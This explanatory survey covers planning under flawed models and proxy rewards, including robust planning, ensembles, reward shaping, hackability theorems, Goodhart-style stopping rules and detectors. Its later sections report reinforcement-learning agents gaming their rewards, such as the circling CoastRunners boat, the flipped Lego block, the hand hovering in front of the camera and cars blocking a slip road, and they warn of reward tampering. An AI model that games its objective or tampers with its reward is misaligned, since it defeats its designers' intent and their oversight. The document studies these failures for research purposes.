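This procedure picks the worst distribution separately for each state and action, so the set must allow every combination of these choices. Researchers call such a set (s,a)-rectangular. Many natural sets are not rectangular. Suppose a stain is either greasy or chalky, and a robot has a wet pad and a dry pad. On grease, the wet pad works 90 per cent of the time and the dry pad 10 per cent. On chalk, the rates are reversed. The set contains just two models, one for each kind of stain.

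If the robot cleans two rooms with the same kind of stain, using the wet pad in the first and the dry pad in the second, the expected number of successes is exactly one for either kind. But backward induction assumes the worst case in each room separately, chalk in the first and grease in the second, and computes 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Neither model in the set gives this value. The result in the first room is also evidence about the stain in the second, so the best plan may depend on earlier results, which a policy based only on the current room cannot use.

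The remedy is to add models in which the two rooms have different stains. The result of 0.2 is then correct, but only because the planner now guards against a situation its designer had ruled out.

Factoring by action also adds caution. In a single room, each pad's worst case is a 10 per cent chance of success, so the planner computes a value of 0.1. A robot that picks a pad by tossing a coin has a 50 per cent chance of success on either stain. The planner can find this better policy under a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, which makes the opponent choose one model for each state before seeing the action. Foffano notes that the optimal policy under this condition may have to be random, whereas an (s,a)-rectangular set always has a deterministic optimal policy.

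A robust planner becomes more cautious as the number of uncertain quantities grows. If a model has ten independent estimates, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval, the planner prepares for all ten true values to lie at the unfavourable end of their intervals. The chance that they all lie there or beyond is about 1 in 10¹⁶. But the chance that all ten intervals contain the true values is only 60 per cent, so a designer who wants a reliable guarantee has to widen the intervals, which makes the planner even more cautious.

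Robust planning can still be less cautious than MOPO with the same error estimate. If the true distribution may differ from the learned one by u, the opponent can move at most a share u of the probability from the best next state to the worst. MOPO's penalty is based on the largest possible difference in value between any two states, while the robust planner uses the actual difference between these two. The robot with the faulty sensor can clean the room at the next step anyway, so the penalty for waiting in the dirt is only 0.055 in the robust calculation, compared with 0.5 under MOPO.

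### Ensembles

Penalties, thresholds and uncertainty sets all require an estimate of the model's error. Visit counts provide this estimate when the model is a table. For a neural network, the usual substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where the data contains many examples and different elsewhere, so engineers use the disagreement as the error estimate. Foffano instead trains a second policy that picks, at each simulated step, whichever of three networks is worst for the agent.

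Disagreement often indicates error. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and error on one Half Cheetah dataset. But a rank correlation shows only that larger disagreements tend to go with larger errors. The theorems require an estimate of the error that is never too small, and disagreement can underestimate the error in several ways.

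Networks that learn from the same faulty data make the same mistake. Suppose the robot with the faulty sensor has waited in the dirt 10,000 times. Models fitted to separate samples of this size would all estimate the chance of the room becoming clean at near 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the robot uses this standard deviation as its error estimate, the idle policy's penalised value is 6.01, and the robot again ranks it above the restless policy. Collecting more data brings the networks' estimates closer together, but they stay near the same wrong value.

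Networks can also make the same wrong prediction about situations outside the data. If a robot has only driven on flat floors, every network may predict that it will roll past the top of a staircase as if the floor continued.

The networks in a small ensemble can all err in the same direction by chance. Suppose each of five networks errs independently and is equally likely to be too high or too low. All five will err in the same direction 1 time in 16, which puts the true value outside the range of their predictions. With 400 state-action pairs, this happens for about 25 of them. The planner maximises the penalised return, so it is likely to select pairs where the predictions are too high and the disagreement is too small.

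### Training the model where policies will go

The methods described so far leave the model's errors in place and make the planner avoid them. If the agent can collect more data, it can reduce the errors that a policy could exploit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proposes judging a model by the largest gap between a policy's value in the model and its true value, over all policies of interest.

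Searching for that gap directly is expensive, so they replace it with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It has the same states, actions and true transitions as the real environment, but its reward is the model's error at each step. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the predicted next states, on average, to make them match the real ones. If values change by at most L per unit of distance between states, then

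largest value gap ≤ g × L × the best return in this error-seeking problem.

The reason is close to MOPO's derivation. A policy's value gap is the sum of its visit counts times the effect of the error at each visit, and this sum looks like a return. MOPO subtracts the errors from the reward to keep the agent away from them, but here the errors are the whole reward, so the agent seeks them out. The theorem gives only an upper bound. The policy that accumulates the most error doesn't always have the largest value gap, because some errors don't affect the return.

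In each round of the resulting algorithm:

1. A network called the critic learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones.
2. The model learns to produce transitions that the critic cannot tell apart.
3. The agent collects new data where the critic still finds large differences.

The guarantee depends on a coverage constant, which limits how often any policy of interest visits a state-action pair relative to that pair's share of the data. With g = 0.9, rewards up to 1, a coverage constant of 100 and an average total variation error of 0.001, the estimated value of any such policy is off by at most 0.9. There is no guarantee if a policy can reach a state-action pair that is absent from the data.

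Dann and colleagues tested prediction accuracy on five simulated robots. The initial data under-represented situations with abrupt dynamics, such as feet hitting the ground or joints reaching their limits. In these critical situations, a conventionally trained model's error was 1.55 to 2.20 times that of their method. Some of the gain comes from having more and better-placed samples, because the conventional model had only the initial data. On the simplest robot, a pendulum, the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the critical situations fell by more than half.

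In a second, fairer comparison, both methods had a million steps in the real environment, here a physics simulator, but the conventional one collected its data by trying to earn reward. A new policy then trained entirely inside each finished model, without pessimism. Policies trained in the new method's models came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks, while those trained in the conventional models failed on three.

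The method cannot help an agent limited to a fixed dataset. It also sends the agent to the places where the model's predictions are worst, which is harmless in a physics simulator but may be harmful with a physical robot.

### Is explicit pessimism necessary?

Most methods for fixed datasets combine a penalty with short simulated runs. NEUBAY, which Ni and colleagues introduced in December 2025, uses neither. It trains 100 networks and treats each as a possible version of the world. It picks one at random for each simulated run and trains a policy to maximise the average return across all 100. The policy has a memory, so it can use what happens early in an episode to work out which version it is in.

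They illustrate the idea with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains no plays of the second. With a large enough penalty, an agent always plays the first machine. An agent without the penalty tries the second machine and then settles on the better of the two. Suppose it tries the second machine ten times in 100 plays. It wins about 40 more times than the cautious agent if that machine pays out 90 per cent of the time, and about 4 fewer if it pays out 10 per cent of the time.

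Dropping the penalty made short simulated runs a problem. When a run stops after a few steps, the algorithm uses a second network to estimate the value of the last state. Sims and colleagues (2024) studied states that simulated runs reach only at their last step. No run continues from such a state, so nothing corrects an overestimate of its value, and the policy learns to head for that state. This can happen even with a perfect transition model, so some failures that look like model exploitation may have a different cause.

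Longer runs reduce the problem because discounting shrinks the weight of the final estimate. With g = 0.99, an estimate that is 50 too high adds 47.5 to the predicted return after 5 steps but only 6.7 after 200. NEUBAY therefore continues each run until the networks' disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Stopping at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead cut the average score on D4RL's 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5.

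So NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to set how far it relies on its model. But when a run stops, NEUBAY uses its best estimate of the rest of the episode's value, whereas MOReL treats the rest as worthless.

The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best pessimistic method on each benchmark. In the last two rows, the comparison covers only methods that learn a transition model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
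|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (robotic arm) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze (maze navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was behind on all four averages, and far behind on the mazes. It set a new record on 7 of the 33 datasets, but only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Among datasets with middling behaviour, it was one of the best methods on 5 of 7 with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

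Adding a penalty to NEUBAY isolates the effect of pessimism better than comparing different algorithms does. On D4RL locomotion, the average stayed near 80 with a small penalty and fell to 57.4 with the largest one. On one Hopper dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty hurt performance. No single penalty setting worked for all datasets, and Ni and colleagues chose their other settings for each dataset by checking the policy's performance in the real environment. This is common for the methods they compare against, but it isn't possible for an agent that has only a fixed dataset.

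These results show that an agent can often do well without an explicit penalty, but they do not provide the guarantee that a penalty can. An average over 100 networks is a sound basis for decisions only if the networks represent the real possibilities in roughly the right proportions. For actions outside the data, their predictions reflect how engineers built and trained them. A policy with a high average can also do terribly in some versions of the world. Ni and colleagues' agent can learn from its early mistakes only if it survives them, and they suggest bringing back the penalty where safety is critical.

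## When is a proxy reward safe to optimise?

Suppose the agent knows the true transition model, so the proxy reward is the only source of error. With a model error of d = 0 and a reward error of e, any policy's proxy value differs from its true value by at most He, by the simulation lemma. As with a planner in a wrong model, the agent can lose at most 2He, twice this bound.

With rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is a fraction 2e of the largest possible return, whatever the horizon. An owner who can accept losing a tenth of that return needs e to be at most 0.05. No better bound holds in general. For example, if two actions have true rewards of 2e and 0 and the proxy gives e to both, an agent that optimises the proxy may choose the worse action and lose 2e at every step.

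For the cleaning robot, e = 1 and H = 3, so the bound on the loss is 6, although the largest possible return is 3 and the actual loss is 0.99. The bound is this large because it covers a proxy that underrates the tidy policy by 3 and overrates the bin-emptying plan by 3. The robot's proxy underrates both, the tidy policy by 1.89 and the plan by 0.18.

A small e may not help much when the agent can only rarely earn a reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal worth M, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives M/20 instead of nothing, so an agent optimising the proxy stays there forever. Let M = 1, and suppose the best policy reaches the goal once every 100 steps. That policy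 earns 0.01 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 0.05 per step under the proxy and nothing under the true reward. The agent loses all the reward it could have earned, but this loss of 0.01 per step is well within the bound of 0.1 per step.

### Changes that never alter the ranking

The bound also depends on reward differences that don't change the agent's behaviour. Adding 0.5 to every entry in the robot's proxy reduces e from 1 to 0.5 and the bound from 6 to 3. The robot still empties its bin, because every policy gains exactly 1.5. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies either. Adding a constant is safe only if the agent cannot affect the length of the episode. If the robot could end the episode by switching itself off, subtracting 1 from every reward might make that its best option.

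Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another safe change, potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding rewards that guide an agent towards a distant goal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

g × Φ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s', with g = 1 if there is no discounting. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so over an episode of H steps only the two ends remain:

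new return = old return + g^H × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The policy does not affect the first state. In an endless task with g below 1 and bounded potentials, the term for the last state goes to zero, so every policy's value from a given start changes by the same amount.

Suppose a clean room has a potential of 1 and a dirty room 0, with no discounting. The potential-based reward is then 1 whenever the room becomes clean and −1 whenever it becomes dirty. Cleaning, emptying the bin and cleaning again earns 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as cleaning once. The robot's proxy gives 1 per cleaning but subtracts only 0.1 for emptying the bin, so each further round earns 0.9. With a penalty of 1, the proxy equals the potential-based reward, which is why that penalty stopped the bin-emptying at every horizon. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that do not come from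 a potential.

With a finite horizon, potential-based shaping can change which policy is optimal if the last state has a nonzero potential. Suppose a robot has one step left. It can clean up a spill for a reward of 1 or drive to its charger for a reward of 0, and its designer gave the charger a potential of 2 and every other place 0. With shaping, driving to the charger earns 2 and cleaning earns 1, so the robot leaves the spill. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that practical training always has this bias because it has to cut episodes off at some point.

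The remedy is to set the potential after the final step to 0, whatever the final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no later step would subtract it. The robot then earns 1 for cleaning and 0 for driving. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, as a side effect, if only the goal gives a reward, all episodes that begin in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, even those that came close.

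According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), potential-based shaping, positive scaling and adding constants are the only changes of this kind that preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the transitions or rewards. A designer who knows the environment can make other changes too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set that preserves optimal policies. For example, lowering the true reward for waiting in a dirty room would leave the tidy policy optimal. But these results only help a designer adjust a reward that is already right, because shaping a flawed proxy preserves its flaws.

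### Unhackable rewards

A proxy might be safe without ranking policies exactly as the true reward does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Exploitable transition models cause the same kind of reversal. If no pair of policies is reversed, the rewards are unhackable, even if one reward ties two policies that the other ranks. Switching to a policy with a higher value under an unhackable proxy therefore never reduces the true value.

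To see how rarely this happens, it helps to draw policies as points on a map. Take the robot's endless task with g = 0.9, and policies that do not depend on the time step. The four discounted visit counts always add up to 10, and the robot can only be in a clean room if it has cleaned it or stayed there. These two constraints leave two free numbers, which we can take to be how often the robot cleans and how often it waits in a clean room. All possible policies fill a triangle with these corners:

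| Policy | Cleaning | Waiting in a clean room | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cleans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy | 1.10 | 8.90 | 0.99 | 9.89 |
| Always cleans, always empties the bin | 5.52 | 0 | 4.52 | 4.97 |

A policy's value is the sum of reward times visit count, so both values are linear on this map:

- proxy value = 0.819 × cleaning + 0.01 × waiting in a clean room
- true value = 0.9 × cleaning + 1 × waiting in a clean room

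The proxy's numbers already include the penalties for emptying the bin.

From any point inside the triangle, the robot can move a short distance in any direction by adjusting its action probabilities. If it cleans 0.1 times more and waits in a clean room 0.2 times less, the proxy value rises by 0.08 and the true value falls by 0.11, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

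The same reasoning proves the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues. Two lines pass through any point inside the triangle, one joining policies with the same proxy value and the other joining policies with the same true value. If the lines cross, one of the wedges between them contains policies with a higher proxy value and a lower true value than the point does. If the lines coincide, the two rewards increase either in opposite directions, which makes them hackable, or in the same direction. In the second case they rank all policies identically, because lines of equal value are straight and parallel across the whole map. With more states and actions, planes replace the lines.

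The theorem therefore covers any set of policies that contains an open subset. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The theorem makes no assumption about the transition model.

As with model errors, excluding bad policies doesn't help, because the set of nearly optimal policies still contains an open subset. For example, if the robot always cleans a dirty room but empties its bin 99 per cent of the time instead of every time, the proxy value falls from 4.525 to 4.507, while the true value rises from 4.97 to 5.00.

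### Finite sets of policies

On finite sets of policies, unhackable proxies usually exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which has a higher true reward.

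Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in importance also depends on the true values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These examples depend on the robot having only eight possible plans. Suppose it can also choose between plans at random. Cleaning only the attic 90 per cent of the time, and nothing otherwise, then scores higher than always cleaning only the kitchen on the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom (0.9 against 0), but lower on the true reward (0.9 against 1), so the proxy and true reward are now a hackable pair. Most deep reinforcement learning gradually changes action probabilities, so it searches a continuous set of policies even if the final policy is deterministic.

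The existence proof for finite policy sets gradually changes the true reward into its negative without passing through a trivial reward. At some point, the changing reward must reverse the ranking of two policies, which must first tie. The reward at the first tie is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

For the original cleaning robot with deterministic policies, we can find such a reward by lowering one entry of the true reward, the 1 for waiting in a clean room. The ranking of policies stays the same until that entry reaches about 0.4475, where the tidy policy ties with always emptying the bin. The resulting reward is unhackable, but an agent that maximises it may pick either the tidy policy, with a true value of 9.89, or always emptying the bin, with a true value of 4.97. Unhackability ensures that raising the proxy value never lowers the true value, but it doesn't ensure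 that a policy with the highest proxy value has a high true value.

The original theorem applied to every finite set containing two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this is slightly too broad, because the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The simplest exception is a set of two policies. A reward that ranks them the same way as the true reward is equivalent to it, one that ranks them the opposite way is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial on that set. The paper calls the oversight minor, since larger sets rarely have all their visit counts on one line.

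### Leaving something out

Overlooking the kitchen did little harm in the three-room example, partly because cleaning one room didn't stop the robot from cleaning another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the case where everything the owner cares about competes for the same resources. The true utility depends on several attributes of the world, and the proxy on only some of them. They prove that if the agent keeps increasing the proxy and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. This happens because the agent can reduce any omitted attribute that is above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

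A second theorem gives conditions under which this makes the owner worse off. Suppose a robot has 10 hours a week to clean floors and windows, and its owner's utility is ln(floor hours) + ln(window hours). With 5 hours for each, the utility is 3.22. The proxy counts only floors, so the robot gives the windows as little time as it can.

| Least possible window time | Owner's utility |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.20 |
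| 0.1 hours | −0.01 |
| 0.001 hours | −4.61 |

The damage is unlimited here because the owner's utility falls without bound as the windows get less time. In a task with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss could not exceed the horizon. Skalse and colleagues add that the result applies only where each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit than the last and requires giving up more of the others. Their own theorem needs neither condition, but it doesn't show how much harm a hackable proxy does.

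### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Optimising a flawed proxy often works at first but later stops working. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the map of visit counts to explain why. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start optimising it.

Suppose the cleaning robot starts with a lazy policy, which cleans a dirty room half the time and waits in a clean one 90 per cent of the time. The robot then changes its visit counts in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest.

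| Stage | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.37 | 7.56 |
| Always cleans a dirty room, empties the bin 29 per cent of the time | 2.58 | 7.67 |
| Always cleans, always empties the bin | 4.52 | 4.97 |

In the first stage, the robot cleans more reliably and empties its bin more often, and on balance its owner gains slightly. The path then reaches the edge of the triangle, where the robot cleans a dirty room 100 per cent of the time. From there the path follows the edge, and the robot can raise the proxy value further only by making more dirt.

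The angle between two rewards measures how well they agree. Each reward is a direction in the space of visit counts, after we remove the parts no policy can affect, such as constants. If the angle is 0, the rewards rank all policies identically. If it is below 90 degrees, following the proxy's direction from a point inside the set of possible visit counts raises the true value at first. For the robot, the angle is 87 degrees when measured with all four visit counts, so the initial gain is small.

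At each edge, the optimisation path turns further away from the proxy's direction, because the easiest gains come first. More optimisation therefore makes the true reward more likely to fall, since the further the path has turned, the more likely it is to lead away from the true reward too.

### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues turn this geometry into a rule for stopping. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the next stretch of the path is at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. While this sum is no more than 90 degrees, the stretch cannot lower the true value. Once it exceeds 90 degrees, some reward within θ of the proxy would lose value, so the agent should stop. In terms of quantities the agent can compute, it stops when

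proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction,

where the distance is between the visit counts before and after the step. Among the points on the path, this one has the highest guaranteed true value.

For the lazy robot, the stretch along the edge is at about 40 degrees to the proxy. With the correct limit of 87 degrees, the sum is 127, so the robot stops at the edge with a true value of 7.67. If its designer wrongly believes the limit is 45 degrees, the sum is 85, so the robot continues and ends with a true value of 4.97.

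Caution also has a disadvantage if the proxy is exactly right. A designer who allowed for an angle of 87 degrees would then stop the robot at 2.58, when it could have reached 4.52.

To find out how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues ran value iteration on small simulated problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random MDPs with up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing intensity, starting from nearly random behaviour.

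The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule, given the correct angle, prevented every such fall but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It lost less when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The 19.3 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because designers don't choose rewards at random. It also leaves out proxies that are bad from the start. If the cleaning robot begins by choosing every action with a coin toss, its true value along the steepest path only rises, from 4.71 to 4.97. This doesn't count as a fall, even though the robot ends up with half the tidy policy's true value.

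The rule is hard to apply in large environments, where computing visit counts takes a lot of computation. The designer also needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which nobody has written down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a costly but reliable source, such as expert judgement.

### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that unhackability is too strict to describe the proxies people use. Over the set of all policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that are trivial or equivalent to the true reward. They also reject uniform limits on the reward error, because realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

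Skalse and colleagues called their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts policies with a low proxy value and a high true value as evidence against a proxy, even if no agent would ever find them. In their example, a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggested ignoring small reversals, or weighting each one by how likely training is to encounter it.

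Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from how designers choose proxies. A designer imagines typical behaviour and picks a reward that correlates with the true reward under it. In their traffic example, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everyone's journeys. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys.

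Their definition has two parts:

- A reward is a correlated proxy for a base policy if its correlation with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them.
- A correlated proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the base policy.

The proxy can therefore be wrong by any amount in states that the base policy never reaches. In the traffic simulator, the trained cars blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Cars already on the motorway sped up, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on the slip roads, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal the problem.

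Whether the cleaning robot's proxy is safe to optimise depends on the base policy. The table again uses g = 0.9, and maximising the proxy always leads to a true value of 4.97.

| Base policy | Correlation between proxy and true reward | True value of the base policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every action | 0.61 | 4.71 | Correlated, not hackable |
| Lazy | 0.19 | 7.56 | Correlated, hackable |
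| Tidy | −1 | 9.89 | Not a correlated proxy |

The correlation is −1 for the tidy policy because that policy only cleans or waits in a clean room, and the two rewards rank these actions in opposite orders. Cleaning earns 0.9 under both rewards, while waiting earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. A designer who checked the correlation on recordings of a tidy robot would have noticed the flaw, but one who checked it on random behaviour would have concluded that the proxy was fairly good.

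A poor base policy also sets a low standard. By this definition, bin-emptying is not reward hacking when the base policy is tossing coins, even though the tidy policy would earn twice as much. The choice of base policy therefore matters as much as the correlation. A designer who relies on either has to keep the optimised policy close to the behaviour on which the proxy was checked.

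## What happened when agents were trained on flawed rewards?

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game does not directly reward progress round the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced, as it tends to when people play to win.

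OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

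The score worked as a proxy when people played because they were trying to finish the race anyway, but the agent had no incentive to play as they did. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that is not derived from a potential, which is why the boat could earn the points for three more targets on every lap.

### A collection of 60 cases

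Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind collected around 60 examples of what they call specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up a block and placing it is hard, so the agent flipped the red block over, which left its bottom face on top. A better reward would also have required the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one, but designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

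In another example, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The designer fitted the reward to these judgements instead of specifying it directly. The agent exploited a weakness in the judgements by learning to hover the hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked like a grasp. Other entries in the collection involve simulator bugs. In one, a robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

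Krakovna and colleagues also warn of reward tampering, in which an agent changes the reward signal itself. Designers usually assume the agent's actions cannot affect how the reward is computed. That assumption holds in a sealed simulator, but in the real world the reward function is stored on a computer that the agent may be able to reach.

The failures in the collection are varied, but the collection cannot be used to estimate how common they are because it leaves out all the agents that did what their designers wanted.

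### Testing more capable agents

A very good learning algorithm may find an intricate flaw that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker agent may end up closer to what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues raised this possibility, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied it systematically in four simulated environments:

- **Traffic.** The agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, where a slip road joins a motorway or where the lanes narrow. It observes only its own cars and the ones directly in front of and behind them.
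- **Pandemic.** Each day the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- **Blood glucose.** Every five minutes the agent chooses an insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes, based on four hours of glucose readings and past doses.
- **Riverraid.** The agent flies a plane in an Atari video game and sees only the screen.

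The agents had no access to the simulators' rules. They learned by trial and error using standard model-free algorithms, so they had no learned transition model to exploit.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies of three kinds. A proxy with the wrong weights includes all the things the designer cares about but weights them incorrectly. A proxy with the wrong concept uses a different quantity to represent the same idea. The cleaning robot's proxy, for instance, counts cleanings instead of time spent clean. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing in only part of the environment. For example, a city that monitors traffic only on its motorways may push congestion into local streets.

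They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true return.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True return as the network grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Concept | Sudden fall |
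| Traffic | Measures speed only near the slip road | Scope | Sudden fall |
| Pandemic | Counts health too little | Weights | No fall |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Counts smooth movement too little | Weights | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No fall |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Fall, but not sudden |

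The true return fell for five of the nine proxies, four of them suddenly. Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four and wrong concepts in three out of four, but there are too few cases to show that one kind is generally worse.

The larger networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. Since a larger network does not always make a more capable agent, Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways, each in a single environment:

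- In Riverraid, they trained the agent for longer. The true return rose at first and then fell.
- In traffic, they let the agent control acceleration more finely. The proxy return stayed about the same while the true return fell.
- In the pandemic, they tested more of the population, which gave the agent better information. The proxy return again stayed about the same, and the true return fell slightly.

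The Riverraid result shows that a proxy can look safe in one test but not in another. The agent's proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. This flaw did not reduce the true reward as the network grew, but it did with longer training.

### Why the drops were sudden

In the traffic task with average speed as the proxy, small networks let their cars merge from the slip road, which slowed motorway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Laidlaw and colleagues later based their traffic example on this behaviour.

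An invented example shows how stopping a car can raise the average speed but also lengthen the average journey. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the slip road. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second and cover a kilometre in 36 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second, and the average speed of all 21 rises to 28.6. But if the stopped car waits five minutes before driving its kilometre, the average time rises from 36 to 48 seconds. A stationary car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while its wait can increase the average journey time without limit.

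Merging and blocking are different strategies, and a network just capable enough to find blocking may switch to it completely. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition. A designer who tested a series of networks, each slightly larger than the last, and extended the trend would not have foreseen the next switch.

In Riverraid, a seemingly bad proxy produced good results. It rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score, which players normally earn by destroying enemies. The larger networks flew better, survived much longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which earned a high proxy return.

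Two of the harmful cases depend on whose preferences define the true reward. In the pandemic case, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues count it as politically damaging. A voter who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger network.

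In the blood glucose task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the expected cost to a patient with little money. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment was more expensive overall, but a richer patient might still choose it for the lower health risk. The traffic cases are clearer failures, because few people would want a car to stay on the slip road forever.

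Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply bad. For each network size, they measured the correlation between proxy and true returns over 30 episodes, once early in training and once when the proxy return was highest. The correlation was strongly positive in most cases, but true returns still fell. It was usually lower at the second measurement, so a designer who measured it on an early policy would have been too optimistic about the trained one.

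### Detecting a harmful policy

A designer who cannot observe the true reward might still notice when an agent starts to behave strangely. Pan and colleagues tested this with a detector that compared each new policy's action probabilities at each step with those of a trusted policy, then scored the new policy based on the differences. The trusted policy had an acceptable but not outstanding true return.

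They tested the detectors on 74 policies, 38 of them harmful. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random harmful policy above a random acceptable one, which would be 50 per cent for a detector guessing at random.

| Task | Policies (harmful) | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip road, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Slip road, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
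| Slip road, wrong concept | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing lanes, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong concept | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 88.1% |

(The two detectors also use different formulas for the distance between action probabilities, the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the average and the Hellinger distance for the range.)

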